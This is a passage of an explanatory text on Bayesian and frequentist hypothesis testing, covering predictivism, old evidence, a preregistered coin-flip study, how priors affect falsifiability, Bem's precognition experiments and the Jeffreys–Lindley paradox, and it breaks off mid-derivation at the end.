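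Patrick Maher defended predictivism, the view that data support a hypothesis more when they were predicted in advance, with an example about a coin. One person writes down the results of 99 flips and then guesses the hundredth. Another correctly predicts all 99 before they happen and then makes the same guess about the hundredth. Both now have the same data and the same hypothesis, but most people would trust the second person's guess much more. Maher argued that 99 correct predictions are strong evidence of a reliable method of predicting flips, while recording 99 results is no evidence of such a method. This is also why Yudkowsky's envelope is impressive.

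Marc Lange replied that the timing only appears to matter. A list of 100 irregular coin flips is an arbitrary collection of claims, so the truth of the first 99 is no reason to believe the last. If the first 99 flips had alternated between heads and tails, we would have some confidence in our prediction for the next one, even if nobody had noticed the pattern until afterwards.

John Worrall also denies that the order of theory and evidence matters. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, he argues that Maher has found no scientifically significant way in which it does. He thinks the important question is whether scientists used the evidence to build the theory, especially to set the value of an adjustable quantity. Newton's defenders did this with Mercury's orbit. General relativity had no quantity to adjust, so the orbit strongly supported it, even though astronomers had known about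 the orbit's advance for decades.

A marginal likelihood makes the same distinction, and it doesn't depend on when the hypothesis was stated. In Jefferys and Berger's calculation, the data favored general relativity over the adjustable version of Newton's theory by 28.6 to 1. But the calculation works only if its users are honest about the adjustment. If a Newtonian saw the measurement of 41.6 arcseconds, set the adjustable quantity to exactly that, and presented it as what the theory had always implied, the data would favor Newton's theory by about 1.2 to 1.

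Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober gave another reason to value predictions. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass through any ten measurements, including their random errors, and will probably do badly on the eleventh. Statisticians call this overfitting. Someone who predicted the measurements cannot have fitted the curve to their errors. On this account, accommodating known data is not wrong in itself. But people who see only the finished theory may not be able to tell whether it is overfitted, and a successful prediction is a sign that it isn't.

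Douglas and Magnus distinguish strong from weak predictivism in *State of the field*, their survey of the debate. Weak predictivists think, roughly, that prediction matters only as a sign of something else, such as a reliable theorist or a theory that is not overfitted. This position seems more defensible, because Maher's predictor, Yudkowsky's envelope and the overfitted curve all involve something that a reader cannot observe directly. Someone who could inspect the coin, or who knew every model the scientist had tried, would have much less need to know whether the hypothesis came before the data.

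### Old evidence

The philosopher Clark Glymour raised a related problem for Bayesians in 1980. Urbain Le Verrier reported Mercury's unexplained advance in 1859, and Einstein completed general relativity in 1915. By then physicists were certain of the advance, so a Bayesian would presumably say that its probability was 1. But if $P(E)$ is 1, then so is $P(E \mid H)$ for any hypothesis $H$ that might be true, and Bayes' rule gives

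$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)} = P(H).$$

Evidence that everyone already knows therefore cannot raise the probability of any hypothesis. This conclusion goes further than predictivism, which says only that old evidence counts for less than new evidence. Yet physicists regarded Mercury's orbit as some of the best evidence for Einstein's theory of general relativity, even though they knew about the orbit before he proposed the theory.

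One reply is to calculate as if nobody knew about the advance of Mercury's perihelion. This fits Jaynes's view that a prior leaves out the data under analysis, regardless of when they became known. Jefferys and Berger also calculated this way. They derived the probabilities of the measurement from the theories and ignored the fact that astronomers had already made it. But it is hard to say what people would have believed if they had not known about the advance. Physicists might have had more confidence in Newton's theory, and Einstein might have developed a different theory.

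Daniel Garber suggested instead that Einstein learned a mathematical fact in 1915, that general relativity implies the advance, and that learning it could raise his confidence in the theory. His account explains why Einstein was excited, but not why the orbit is still evidence for the theory today, when students may learn about the orbit and Einstein's explanation of it in the same lecture.

The old-evidence problem is less serious for someone who reports only a Bayes factor. The probability of an advance of 41.6 arcseconds under general relativity depends only on the theory and the measuring instruments, so it doesn't change when people learn the result. But someone still has to choose the parameter prior for a rival theory, and knowing the result may influence that choice.

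### A prediction about coins

Researchers can't fit a prediction to a result that doesn't exist yet. In 2007, the mathematicians Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery published a physical model of coin flipping. People usually make a coin wobble when they flip it, and the model implies that a wobbling coin spends more time in the air with its starting side facing up. It should therefore land on that side slightly more often than not. To estimate the effect, they measured the wobble in real flips, using high-speed cameras and coins with ribbons attached, and predicted that a coin would land on its starting side about 51 per cent of the time.

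Su estimated in *Are Coins Fair?* that it would take about 250,000 flips to distinguish 51 per cent from 50 with any confidence. That estimate is cautious, because with that many flips 51 per cent would be ten standard errors above one half. Two students at Berkeley, Janet Larwood and Priscilla Ku, had flipped coins 40,000 times, and their combined results were ambiguous. Larwood, who always started with heads up, saw the coin land on the side it started on 51.2 per cent of the time, and Ku, who always started with tails up, saw this 50.1 per cent of the time.

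Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023) collected 350,757 coin flips for *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*. Forty-eight people, nearly all of them co-authors, flipped coins of 44 types in sequences of about 100. Each person chose the starting side of the first flip at random, caught the coin in the hand, recorded the result, and started the next flip with whichever side had landed up. They filmed themselves, and some flipped in "marathons" of up to 12 hours.

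Before collecting the data, Bartoš and colleagues registered the two hypotheses they would compare. One was that the chance of a coin landing on the side it started on is exactly one half. The other was a prior for that chance, centred on 51 per cent, with about 95 per cent of its probability between 50 and 52 per cent and none below 50. The width was their own interpretation of "about 51 per cent", and it mattered because the result was slightly lower. The coins landed on the same side 178,079 times, or 50.77 per cent. If the flips were independent and all had the same chance, this would be 2.7 standard errors below 51 per cent, so a significance test would reject a prediction of exactly 51 per cent.

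The Bayes factor for the registered comparison was $1.76 \times 10^{17}$ in favour of a same-side bias. After seeing the data, Bartoš and colleagues noticed that people differed a great deal, with individual same-side shares ranging from 48.7 to 60.1 per cent. They therefore fitted another model, in which each person has a different bias, and the Bayes factor fell to 2,359. In the published version (2025), they also repeated both analyses without the four people whose shares were above 53 per cent.

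| Analysis | Registered in advance? | Bayes factor for a same-side bias |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the same bias | Yes | $1.76 \times 10^{17}$ |
| People have different biases | No | 2,359 |
| Same bias, without four people | No | $1.28 \times 10^{8}$ |
| Different biases, without four people | No | 787 |

The later model is more believable than the registered one. If people differ, a few unusual flippers can shift the average, and hundreds of thousands of flips by 48 people are weaker evidence about coin flipping in general than the same number by a large crowd. Under the later model, the average is only about 4 standard errors above one half, compared with 9 in the registered analysis. Keeping to the registered model, which turned out to be wrong, would have greatly overstated the evidence. There is also little reason to suspect the team of data dredging, because the change weakened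 their main finding.

Following a reviewer's suggestion, Bartoš and colleagues also found that the bias seemed to shrink with practice, from an average of about 51.5 per cent at the start to almost nothing after about 10,000 flips. Nobody had predicted this, and the researchers say that tiredness or boredom, rather than practice, might explain it. They also admit that the flippers knew which hypothesis they were testing, so some could have influenced the results. They think this unlikely, and an audit of the videos found nothing suspicious.

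### What preregistration adds

For a frequentist, the p-value is supposed to describe the error rate of a procedure, and a registered plan specifies that procedure. Without the plan, nobody knows how many tests to correct for. If researchers depart from it after seeing the data, as the coin flippers did, the usual error rates no longer apply exactly, even if the new analysis is better.

For a Bayesian, registering the plan does not change the Bayes factor. Bartoš and colleagues would have got $1.76 \times 10^{17}$ from the same hypotheses and data if they had registered nothing. But the registration shows readers that they didn't adapt their prior to the results. Adapting it would have gained them little here, since even a prior concentrated on exactly 50.77 per cent would have increased the Bayes factor by only about 6.5 times. With weaker evidence, such as 60 heads in 100 flips, a convenient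 choice of alternative can reverse the conclusion, so registering the parameter prior is most useful in small studies.

A registered plan can also include the model prior. Few researchers include one, since readers can supply their own, but doing so would answer the objection that people always find their discoveries plausible in hindsight. Likelihoodists use no priors, but they still benefit from a plan because it shows them what data to expect. If a plan mentions 20 outcomes and the paper reports one, readers can ask about the other 19.

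Mayo sees a contradiction in the movement to reform science. Reformers recommend preregistration to control error rates, but many also recommend Bayes factors, which do not depend on error rates. She suggests that people who use Bayes factors should also report how severely their claims have been tested. She overstates the contradiction, because Bayesians have their own reasons to want a record of priors and planned data. But she is right that a study that followed its plan can have the same Bayes factor as one whose researchers searched until they found something, so readers need to know more than the Bayes factor.

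Preregistration has the same weakness as the envelope, because someone can register 20 studies and publish only the one that worked. A public register helps only if other people check how many studies were registered.

A hypothesis that comes from searching old data can still be predesignated for new data. Aust and colleagues took the prior for their heads-up flipper from the coin study. The practice effect could also be predesignated for a new study. Bartoš and colleagues recommend using many people who each flip at most a few thousand times, since the bias seems largest at the beginning. In an informal experiment, 820 people flipped a coin ten times each, and it landed on the same side 50.87 per cent of the time. This is in the predicted direction, but with only 8,200 flips it is less than two standard errors above one half.

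## Does an explicit prior make a hypothesis easier to falsify?

When Bartoš and his colleagues registered their prediction about coin flips, they put most of the probability on a 50 to 52 per cent chance that a coin lands the same way up as it started. If they had treated every chance from 50 to 100 per cent as equally likely, the same flips would have given a Bayes factor more than 30 times smaller. But the narrow prior was riskier, because a same-side share of 55 per cent would have counted heavily against it and not against the wider one.

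A parameter prior makes a composite hypothesis explicit, so that it gives a probability to every result. This seems to make the hypothesis easier to refute, but some priors do the opposite. ("Refute" here means that a rival predicted the data much better.)

### Why vague hypotheses pay a penalty

The probabilities that a hypothesis gives to all the possible results must add up to one:

$$\sum_x P(x \mid H) = 1.$$

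A hypothesis can therefore make some results more probable only by making others less probable. This is why 60 heads slightly favoured a fair coin over the vague hypothesis under which every chance of heads was equally likely, but favoured a chance of exactly 0.6 over a fair coin by 7.5 to 1.

A sharp hypothesis can also lose badly. With the same 60 heads, the hypothesis that the chance of heads is exactly 0.9 loses to the fair coin by about 4 trillion to 1. In 100 flips, the vague hypothesis loses to the fair coin by at most about 8 to 1, when exactly 50 are heads. But with 90 heads, the vague hypothesis would have lost to the sharp one by 13 to 1.

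### If a result would support a hypothesis, its absence counts against it

For a Bayesian, a result $E$ supports a hypothesis $H$ if it raises the probability of $H$. Before anyone knows whether $E$ will happen, the rules of probability give

$$P(H) = P(H \mid E)\,P(E) + P(H \mid \text{not } E)\,P(\text{not } E).$$

The current probability of $H$ is thus a weighted average of its two possible later values, so if one is higher than $P(H)$, the other must be lower. This is sometimes called the conservation of expected evidence. It holds whenever $E$ is neither certain nor impossible.

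A hypothesis's probability need not rise as much when a prediction succeeds as it falls when the prediction fails, or the reverse. If someone thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or biased, and that a biased coin is equally likely to have any chance of heads, then 70 or more heads in 100 flips would raise the probability of bias from 50 per cent to more than 99.9 per cent. Fewer than 70 would lower it only to about 41 per cent, because 70 or more heads had a probability of only 31 per cent under this vague hypothesis. If the biased coin's chance of heads were exactly 0.9, fewer than 70 heads would reduce the probability of bias almost to zero.

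The rule also limits how much anyone can learn from an easy test. If people give a theory a 50 per cent probability and are 95 per cent sure that it will pass a test, a pass can't raise their confidence in it above about 53 per cent. Popper had a similar reason for wanting tests that a theory had a good chance of failing.

Popper's examples of theories that could fit any data included Freudian psychoanalysis and Marxist sociology. According to van Dongen and colleagues, the complaint was that both the presence and the absence of worker unrest could count as consistent with Marxism. A Bayesian can accept that a theory may be consistent with both outcomes, but cannot treat both as support for it.

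However, this only constrains people who have settled what the theory predicts. Someone can claim that either outcome supports Marxism if they would decide after a strike that it made strikes likely, and after a quiet year that it made quiet years likely. They would be using a different $P(E \mid H)$ in each case, and the equation applies to each one separately.

### Improbable theories and sharp predictions

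Bayesians and Popper can agree about vagueness, even though Bayesians want probable hypotheses and Popper wanted improbable ones, because a low prior probability is different from a sharp prediction. "A ghost controls this coin" is very improbable, but it makes no definite prediction. "This coin from the bank is fair" is probable, yet 100 heads in a row would be overwhelming evidence against it.

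Falsifiability and improbability do go together when a sharp hypothesis is a special case of a vague one, as with Popper's circles and ellipses. Popper was right that the sharper claim then gains more from passing a test, and a Bayesian can agree without regarding improbability as a virtue. Jeffreys, whom van Dongen and colleagues quote, wrote that very accurate predictions are more likely to be found wrong, but "tell us much more if they are found right".

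### The prior as part of the theory

Critics often complain that Bayes factors depend too much on the parameter prior. In *Prior sensitivity in theory testing* (2010), the psychologist Wolf Vanpaemel argues that this is an advantage for psychological theories. A parameter in a psychological model usually stands for something real, such as how quickly people forget, and psychologists often have some theory about it. They can use the prior to state which values the theory rules out and which it makes likely. Vanpaemel concludes that the prior is as much a part of the model as its equation, so a good method of comparing models should be sensitive to it.

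In later work, Vanpaemel added that a test is severe only if the hypothesis rules out results that were otherwise plausible. Van Dongen and colleagues accept this, but point out that Vanpaemel does not say how many plausible results the hypothesis must rule out.

Their own proposal is to measure the severity of a test by how much evidence it can be expected to produce, in either direction:

$$E\big[\,|\log B_{10}|\,\big] = \sum_y p(y)\,|\log B_{10}(y)|.$$

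Here $y$ is a possible result, $p(y)$ is its probability averaged over both hypotheses, and $B_{10}(y)$ is the Bayes factor it would give. Taking the logarithm gives equal weight to evidence of 10 to 1 for a hypothesis and 10 to 1 against it. If the hypotheses make the same predictions, every Bayes factor is 1, its logarithm is zero, and the test can't distinguish between them.

Van Dongen and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary trial of two treatments, A and B, for post-traumatic stress disorder. They compare each of two hypotheses with a background model that allows each treatment any success rate from 0 to 100 per cent. The vague hypothesis puts A's rate below 50 per cent and B's above 50 per cent, which covers a quarter of the possible pairs of rates. The specific hypothesis puts A's rate between 20 and 30 per cent and B's between 70 and 80 per cent, which covers one hundredth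 of the pairs.

| Hypothesis | Patients per treatment | Bayes factor if A succeeds in 25% and B in 75% | Expected evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 20 | 16.5 | 6.32 |
| Specific | 4 | 4.4 | 1.61 |
| Vague | 20 | 3.9 | 3.14 |
| Vague | 4 | 2.6 | 1.25 |

With ideal results, the specific hypothesis gets more support from 8 patients than the vague one gets from 40. No amount of data could favour the vague hypothesis by more than 4 to 1, because it covers a quarter of the possibilities. The limit for the specific hypothesis is 100 to 1. But most possible results would count against the specific hypothesis, some very strongly.

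A technical problem with the measure is that a result that is impossible under one hypothesis has an infinite logarithm, so a single flip to decide between a fair coin and a two-headed one gets an infinite value. A more serious problem is that anyone can make a hypothesis specific by guessing. The hypothesis that the chance of heads is exactly 0.9 allows a very discriminating test against a fair coin, but refuting it is of little interest unless a theory gave someone a reason to believe it.

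In this account, the severity of a test depends on the choice of hypotheses and the design of the experiment. Once the data are in, severity does not affect the Bayes factor. In *My BJPS paper* (Error Statistics, 2025), Mayo, who defines severity by error probabilities, quotes van Dongen and colleagues' admission of this. Van Dongen and colleagues respond that researchers can calculate beforehand how often a design would mislead them. In one example, an experiment uses two groups of 36 people to test whether an effect is zero or 0.4 standard deviations. If the effect is real, the Bayes factor has a 9.6 per cent chance of favouring the wrong hypothesis and a 55 per cent chance of being inconclusive. With 190 people in each group, these chances fall to 0.2 and 1 per cent.

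### Meehl's paradox

The sharp hypothesis that a significance test puts at risk is usually the null hypothesis. The psychologist Paul Meehl complained in the 1960s that, as a result, better experiments made it easier for theories in psychology to pass, whereas in physics they made it harder. Theories in physics typically predict a particular value, so more precise measurements are more likely to expose an error, but theories in psychology typically predict only that one group will score higher than another. Meehl thought that hardly any two groups are exactly equal, so a large enough study will almost always find a significant difference, and a theory with no truth in it has about an even chance of predicting its direction correctly.

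For example, suppose a coin's chance of heads is really 50.2 per cent. One theorist says that the coin favours heads, and another says that its chance of heads is 52 per cent. A test of 100 flips is unlikely to refute either theory. If a million flips give 502,000 heads, the result is 4 standard errors above one half, so a significance test rejects the fair coin and the first theorist can claim success. The same result is 36 standard errors below the second theorist's prediction.

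Meehl also compared two weather forecasts for the next month, which van Dongen and colleagues set in Turin. One is for rain on exactly three days, and the other is for rain on only the third, fourth and seventh. A 30-day month has about a billion possible patterns of wet and dry days. The first forecast allows 4,060 of them and the second allows one, so the second would be much more impressive if it came true.

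Stating a parameter prior puts the researcher's own theory at risk of being falsified. Naming an effect size to calculate power puts the theory at less risk because, as Dienes and Mclatchie point out, researchers rarely believe the effect has exactly that size, or even that this is the smallest size their theory allows.

### When the prior is not the theory

An explicit prior can also make a theory harder to falsify. For example, if a theory says that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.49 and 0.51, no result from 100 flips can count much against it relative to the hypothesis that the coin is fair. If the prior was not fixed in advance, the theorist can also move it towards the result after seeing the data.

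Many researchers use the default prior in their statistical software instead of choosing one. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* compares such priors to the 0.05 significance threshold, because researchers adopt them by convention and not because they suit the problem. It warns that a method that can support the null hypothesis can support it even when it is false. A default prior that assigns high probability to large effects may lead the analysis to favour "no effect" over a theory that predicted only a small effect.

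The behavioural scientist Simonsohn (2019), in *If you think p-values are problematic, wait until you understand Bayes Factors*, makes two related objections. First, a Bayes factor can count against a theory even when the theory predicted the result. In Simonsohn's example, an imaginary economist called Milton predicts that raising the minimum wage by $4 will increase unemployment by between 1 and 10 per cent. Unemployment rises by 1 per cent, and a Bayesian colleague tells Milton that the evidence supports the hypothesis of no effect.

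Suppose the estimate has a standard error of half a percentage point and Milton considers every value from 1 to 10 per cent equally likely. The observed rise is then about twice as probable if there is no effect as it is under Milton's hypothesis, because that hypothesis puts most of its probability on much larger rises. If Milton had predicted 1 to 2 per cent, the same result would have favoured the theory over no effect by about 4.4 to 1. If Milton had predicted anything from −50 to +50 per cent, it would have favoured no effect by about 11 to 1.

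Simonsohn says that the Bayes factor would always count against this last prediction, even though the prediction is never false. This is exaggerated, because an observed rise of 3 per cent would favour it over no effect by about 800,000 to 1. It is also not strange for a prediction that covers everything to lose to a sharp one that fits tolerably well. Still, Milton may reasonably feel misrepresented, because "between 1 and 10 per cent" might have described the values compatible with the theory, and the colleague turned it into a claim that 9 per cent was as likely as 1.

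### Anchoring for rivers and for doors

Simonsohn's second objection is that the alternative may not represent the theory. In another imaginary study, he tests whether people who have just seen a high number guess that rivers are longer, a bias called anchoring. The theory predicts higher guesses after high numbers, but not the size of the effect. He therefore bases his alternative on earlier research on guesses about the height of doors, where the average effect was 0.8 standard deviations. His river study finds an effect of 0.24, with a p-value below 0.0001. Because 0.24 is closer to 0 than to 0.8, he says, the Bayesian analysis will lead him to accept the null hypothesis. But he has refuted only the claim that anchoring works the same way for rivers as for doors.

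Whether the comparison favors the null hypothesis depends on how tightly the alternative's prior clusters around 0.8. If the standard error is 0.06, the observed effect is four standard errors above zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.00006, so the null hypothesis fits badly too.

| Alternative to no effect | Result |
|---|---|
| Exactly 0.8 | About 3 quadrillion to 1 for no effect |
| Bell curve around 0.8, standard deviation 0.1 | 66 to 1 for no effect |
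| Bell curve around 0.8, standard deviation 0.2 | 23 to 1 for an effect |
| Bell curve around 0.8, standard deviation 0.4 | 170 to 1 for an effect |
| Dienes and Mclatchie's rule, scaled to 0.8 | About 430 to 1 for an effect |

The conclusion changes at a standard deviation of about 0.14. A researcher who took the figure of 0.8 from studies of doors would have no good reason to be that confident about rivers. Under Dienes and Mclatchie's rule, which treats small effects as more likely than large ones, the evidence for anchoring is strong.

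Simonsohn's example therefore does not show that a sensible Bayesian would accept the null hypothesis, but he is right that the narrow alternative tests the theory of anchoring combined with an assumption about the size of the effect. The data refute the combination. This is the Duhem–Quine problem again, and Dienes and Mclatchie ask only that such assumptions be simple, informed by evidence and open to criticism. A researcher who reports that "the data support no effect" without mentioning the doors omits the assumption most likely to be wrong.

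### Bem's experiments on precognition

In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments that seemed to show people responding to events that had not yet happened. In the first, 100 participants guessed which of two positions on a computer screen would contain a picture, and the computer chose the position afterwards. When the picture was erotic, they guessed correctly 53.1 per cent of the time, with a p-value of 0.01. Eight of the nine experiments had significant results.

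In *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues (2011) reanalysed the experiments with a default Bayes factor. They did not feel qualified to say how large an effect precognition would have, so they used a standard Cauchy distribution, a curve centred on zero with long tails, as the prior. Of ten tests, one gave substantial evidence for precognition, three gave substantial evidence against it, and six gave very little evidence either way.

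Bem and two Bayesian statisticians, Utts and Johnson, replied in *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?* They objected that the Cauchy prior gave a 57 per cent probability to effects of at least 0.8 standard deviations in size and 6 per cent to effects above 10. If precognition were that strong, its existence would not be in dispute. Effects in psychology are usually around 0.2 or 0.3, and earlier studies of telepathy and similar claims had reported about the same. Bem, Utts and Johnson therefore chose as their prior a bell curve centred on zero, with a 90 per cent probability that the effect was no larger than 0.5 in either direction.

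| Experiment | Bayes factor for precognition, Cauchy prior | Bayes factor for precognition, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 4.94 |
| 7 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 5.88 | 10.12 |
| All nine combined | 0.63 | 13,669 |

Small differences in each experiment become an enormous difference when multiplied together, but multiplying them relies on an assumption. *On Bayes factor functions* explains that multiplying Bayes factors from several studies is not the same as calculating one for a common effect. Suppose someone flips the same coin 100 times on each of two days and gets 60 heads both times. With the uniform prior, each day favours a fair coin by 1.1 to 1, and multiplying gives 1.2 to 1. But 120 heads in 200 flips favours a biased coin by 4.9 to 1. Multiplying assumes that the coin's bias on the second day has nothing to do with its bias on the first. Bem and colleagues stated that they were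 assuming a separate effect size for each experiment. That choice is defensible, but a different one would give a different total.

The two sides also disagreed about the model prior. Wagenmakers and colleagues gave precognition a probability of $10^{-20}$, partly because casinos make a profit. They calculated that a roulette player who foresaw the colour 53.1 per cent of the time, started with 100 euros and bet 10 at a time would have a 48.6 per cent chance of winning a million. With their model prior, even a Bayes factor of 13,669 leaves precognition with a probability of about $10^{-16}$. Bem and colleagues worried that a sceptic could choose a model prior low enough to defeat any evidence. A probability of zero would do that, but enough data could overcome $10^{-20}$. Wagenmakers and colleagues estimated that if the effect in the first experiment were real, about 2,000 participants would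 give a Bayes factor of around $10^{24}$.

Bem and colleagues had the better argument about the parameter prior. The Cauchy distribution described a kind of precognition that nobody believed in, so evidence against it is only weak evidence against the small effect Bem had claimed. But the Bayes factor of 13,669 to 1 favours precognition only over chance, not over every other explanation. Wagenmakers and colleagues pointed out that Bem had tested several kinds of picture and sometimes analysed men and women separately. Selective analysis would also produce small effects in the predicted direction, and neither Bayes factor included it as a rival hypothesis. Bem and colleagues answered that four of the nine experiments were replications of others in the set. According to Bayesian Spectacles' *Yes, Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, Wagenmakers and his group maintained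 that their arguments still held in a further rebuttal, which they never submitted to a journal.

Both sides had chosen their priors after Bem's results were known. Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, avoided this when they repeated the first experiment in many laboratories. Fifteen researchers who accepted Bem's interpretation and fourteen who didn't agreed on the design beforehand. The plan included three priors for the success rate: a uniform prior, a prior based on Bem's original result, and the prior Bem and colleagues had proposed, converted from effect sizes to success rates. The study would support a conclusion only if the Bayes factor exceeded 25 with all three priors and a frequentist test gave the same result.

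Participants guessed correctly 49.89 per cent of the time. In the smallest sample the plan allowed, 37,836 guesses, that rate would favour chance by about 70 to 1 with Bem and colleagues' prior and by about 200 to 1 with the uniform one, so the choice between these priors no longer changes which hypothesis is favoured. The results also contradicted a prediction that precognition's supporters had agreed to beforehand.

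### Reporting more than one prior

The usual remedy for a disputed prior is a sensitivity analysis, in which researchers repeat the calculation with several priors and report whether the conclusion changes. This would have exposed the problem with the anchoring study, because its conclusion changes when the alternative becomes slightly wider. But the result of a sensitivity analysis depends on which priors it includes. Wagenmakers and colleagues did one and reported that the evidence for precognition was negligible or absent over a wide range of priors. Bem and colleagues replied that all of those priors were too spread out. A Cauchy prior with 90 per cent of its probability on effects of 0.5 or less gave a combined Bayes factor of 1,964.

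Researchers can also compare the priors with each other. Bayesian Spectacles' *How to Evaluate a Subjective Prior Objectively* describes a case where a sceptic's null hypothesis beat an optimistic supporter's hypothesis by 26 to 1 and a more conservative supporter's by 5 to 1. Dividing the first ratio by the second shows that the conservative prior predicted the data about five times as well as the optimistic one. The same calculation for Bem's nine experiments favours the bell curve over the Cauchy prior by about 22,000 to 1. This confirms that the Cauchy prior described Bem's results poorly, but the ratio overstates the support for the bell curve, because Bem and colleagues chose it after seeing the results.

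The answers to some questions depend less on the prior. *Prior Sensitivity of Null Hypothesis Bayesian Testing* argues that the usual default widths tend to bias tests of an exact null hypothesis for or against the null, but not tests of hypotheses about direction or order. With a prior that is uniform from 0 to 1, 60 heads in 100 flips slightly favours a fair coin over a biased one, while with a prior that is uniform from 0.3 to 0.7, it favours a biased coin by 2.2 to 1. But if the question is whether the coin favours heads or tails, both priors give about 42 to 1 for heads. A claim about direction, however, is the kind of vague prediction Meehl complained about.

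Bayes factor functions extend sensitivity analysis by plotting the Bayes factor for a series of alternatives, each centred on a different effect size. *On Bayes factor functions* gives an example with 100 observations whose average is one standard error, or 0.1 standard deviations, above zero. The Bayes factor favours the null hypothesis by more than 2.7 to 1 against alternatives centred above 0.12, by more than 20 to 1 above 0.32, and by almost 150 to 1 above 0.5. It approaches 1 for alternatives centred close to zero, because they predict nearly the same data as the null hypothesis. The curve therefore shows that a medium-sized effect is very unlikely, while a tiny one remains possible.

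The priors behind this curve have two peaks, one on each side of zero, and give almost no probability to effects very near zero. This makes them better than the usual defaults at finding evidence for a true null hypothesis, but using them is still a choice. The curve also shows which alternative the data favour most. For a difference between two groups of 15 people that is just over three standard errors from zero, the Bayes factor peaks at 24, at an effect of 0.68. Reporting only that figure would mean fitting the hypothesis to the data.

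For the anchoring study, a curve of exact alternatives would lie above 1 for effects between 0 and 0.48, and below 1 for larger ones. A researcher who had predicted an effect of 0.8 would have to admit that the prediction had failed, but one who had predicted only that high numbers lead to high guesses could point to the part of the curve above 1 and claim that this was what the theory predicted.

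## When the two methods reach opposite verdicts on the same data

Suppose a coin lands heads 501,000 times in a million flips. The two-sided p-value is about 0.046, so a significance test at the usual threshold rejects the hypothesis that the coin is fair. But if we assume that a biased coin is equally likely to have any chance of heads from 0 to 1, the Bayes factor is about 108 to 1 in favour of the fair coin. Both calculations are correct, and Jeffreys used this uniform prior. He noticed this kind of conflict in the 1930s, and it became known as the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox after the Bayesian Dennis Lindley published a paper about it in 1957.

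### The same p-value with more and more data

Suppose that $n$ independent measurements each equal an unknown mean $\mu$ plus a normally distributed error with mean 0 and variance 1. The null hypothesis is that $\mu$ is exactly zero. Under the alternative, $\mu$ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The average of the measurements, $\bar{x}$, lies $z = \sqrt{n}\,\bar{x}$ standard errors from zero.

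If the null hypothesis is true, the average has a bell-shaped distribution around zero with a variance of $1/n$. If the alternative is true, the average varies for two reasons, because the true mean could be anywhere the prior allows and because the measurements contain errors. The two variances add up to $1 + 1/n$. Dividing the first density by the second at the observed average gives the Bayes factor in favour of the null hypothesis, which is the Neptune formula turned upside down, with $n$ in place of $\lambda$:

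$$B_{01} = \sqrt{1+n}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{z^2}{2}\cdot\frac{n}{1+n}\right).$$

The square root is the ratio of the two distributions' widths. The null hypothesis concentrates its probability close to zero, while the alternative spreads it over a range $\sqrt{1+n}$ times as wide, so an average near zero is that many times more probable under the null hypothesis. The exponential counts against the null hypothesis and shrinks as the average moves away from zero. For a fixed $z$, it soon levels off as $n$ grows, while the square root grows without limit.

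In the following table $z$ is always 1.96, so the two-sided p-value is 0.05 in every row.

| Measurements | Observed average | Square root | Exponential | Bayes factor for the null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 | 3.3 | 0.174 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.196 | 10 | 0.149 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.0196 | 100 | 0.147 | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00196 | 1,000 | 0.146 | 147 |

The Bayes factor passes 1 at about 42 measurements. The approximation from p-values that Aust and colleagues revived gives almost the same figures for the last three rows (1.5, 15 and 150).

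With 10,000 measurements, only true means between 0 and 0.039 fit the observed average better than zero does, and the alternative assigns them 1.6 per cent of its probability. Nearly all the rest is on means that fit much worse. With ten measurements, the means that fit better than zero run from 0 to 1.24, and the alternative assigns them 39 per cent. In every row the best-fitting mean makes the data 6.8 times as probable as zero does, but in large samples the alternative assigns little probability to means near it.

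The rows are separate experiments, not stages of one experiment. If the true mean were 0.1, 10,000 measurements would give an average about ten standard errors from zero, and both methods would overwhelmingly reject the null hypothesis. The methods conflict when a very large sample gives a barely significant result, which means the observed effect is very small.

### Half the probability on a single point

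With Jeffreys's model prior, which puts half the probability on exactly zero, the posterior probability of the null hypothesis is 37 per cent in the first row, 60 per cent in the second, 94 per cent in the third and more than 99 per cent in the fourth. Putting less prior probability on zero would lower these figures without changing the Bayes factors.

A Bayesian whose prior is only the bell curve, without the lump at zero, gets a very different answer. After 10,000 measurements averaging 0.0196, the posterior distribution is a bell curve centred on that average with a standard deviation of 0.01. It gives a 97.5 per cent probability that the mean is above zero, in agreement with a one-sided p-value of 0.025. The paradox therefore divides Bayesians from one another as well as from frequentists, because a Bayesian whose prior includes the lump concludes from the same data that the mean is probably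 exactly zero.

Whether it is sensible to give exact zero half the probability depends on the subject. A physicist may believe that some quantity is exactly zero because a law implies it, but someone who agrees with Meehl about groups of people will see no reason to give exact equality that much probability. A common defence is that the exact value stands for a narrow band of negligible values. Suppose the null hypothesis is that the mean is between −0.01 and 0.01, with every value in the band equally likely, and the alternative is the bell curve outside it. The 10,000 measurements then favour the null hypothesis by about 25 to 1, so the conflict doesn't depend on taking the point literally. With a million measurements averaging 0.00196, the mean is almost certainly inside the band. A significance test can still reject exact zero, but that would matter to few people who had chosen the band.

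Patra and Jha warn that a Bayes factor favouring an exact zero over a wide alternative doesn't by itself show that the effect is too small to matter. To test whether it is, they recommend comparing a band of negligible effects with everything outside it, as in this example.

### How much evidence a p-value of 0.05 can provide

Long before the two methods reach opposite verdicts, they disagree about the strength of the evidence. In 2001 Thomas Sellke, M. J. Bayarri and James Berger published a limit on how strongly a given p-value can count against a null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the p-value has a density of 1. If the alternative is true, small p-values should be more likely than large ones. One simple way to describe this is with the density $\xi p^{\xi-1}$, where $\xi$ is between 0 and 1 and lower values make small p-values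 more common. The Bayes factor against the null hypothesis is then this density divided by 1. Choosing $\xi$ to make it as large as possible, which means setting $\xi$ to $-1/\ln p$, gives

$$B_{10} \le -\frac{1}{e\,p\ln p}$$

for any p-value below $1/e$, or about 0.37.

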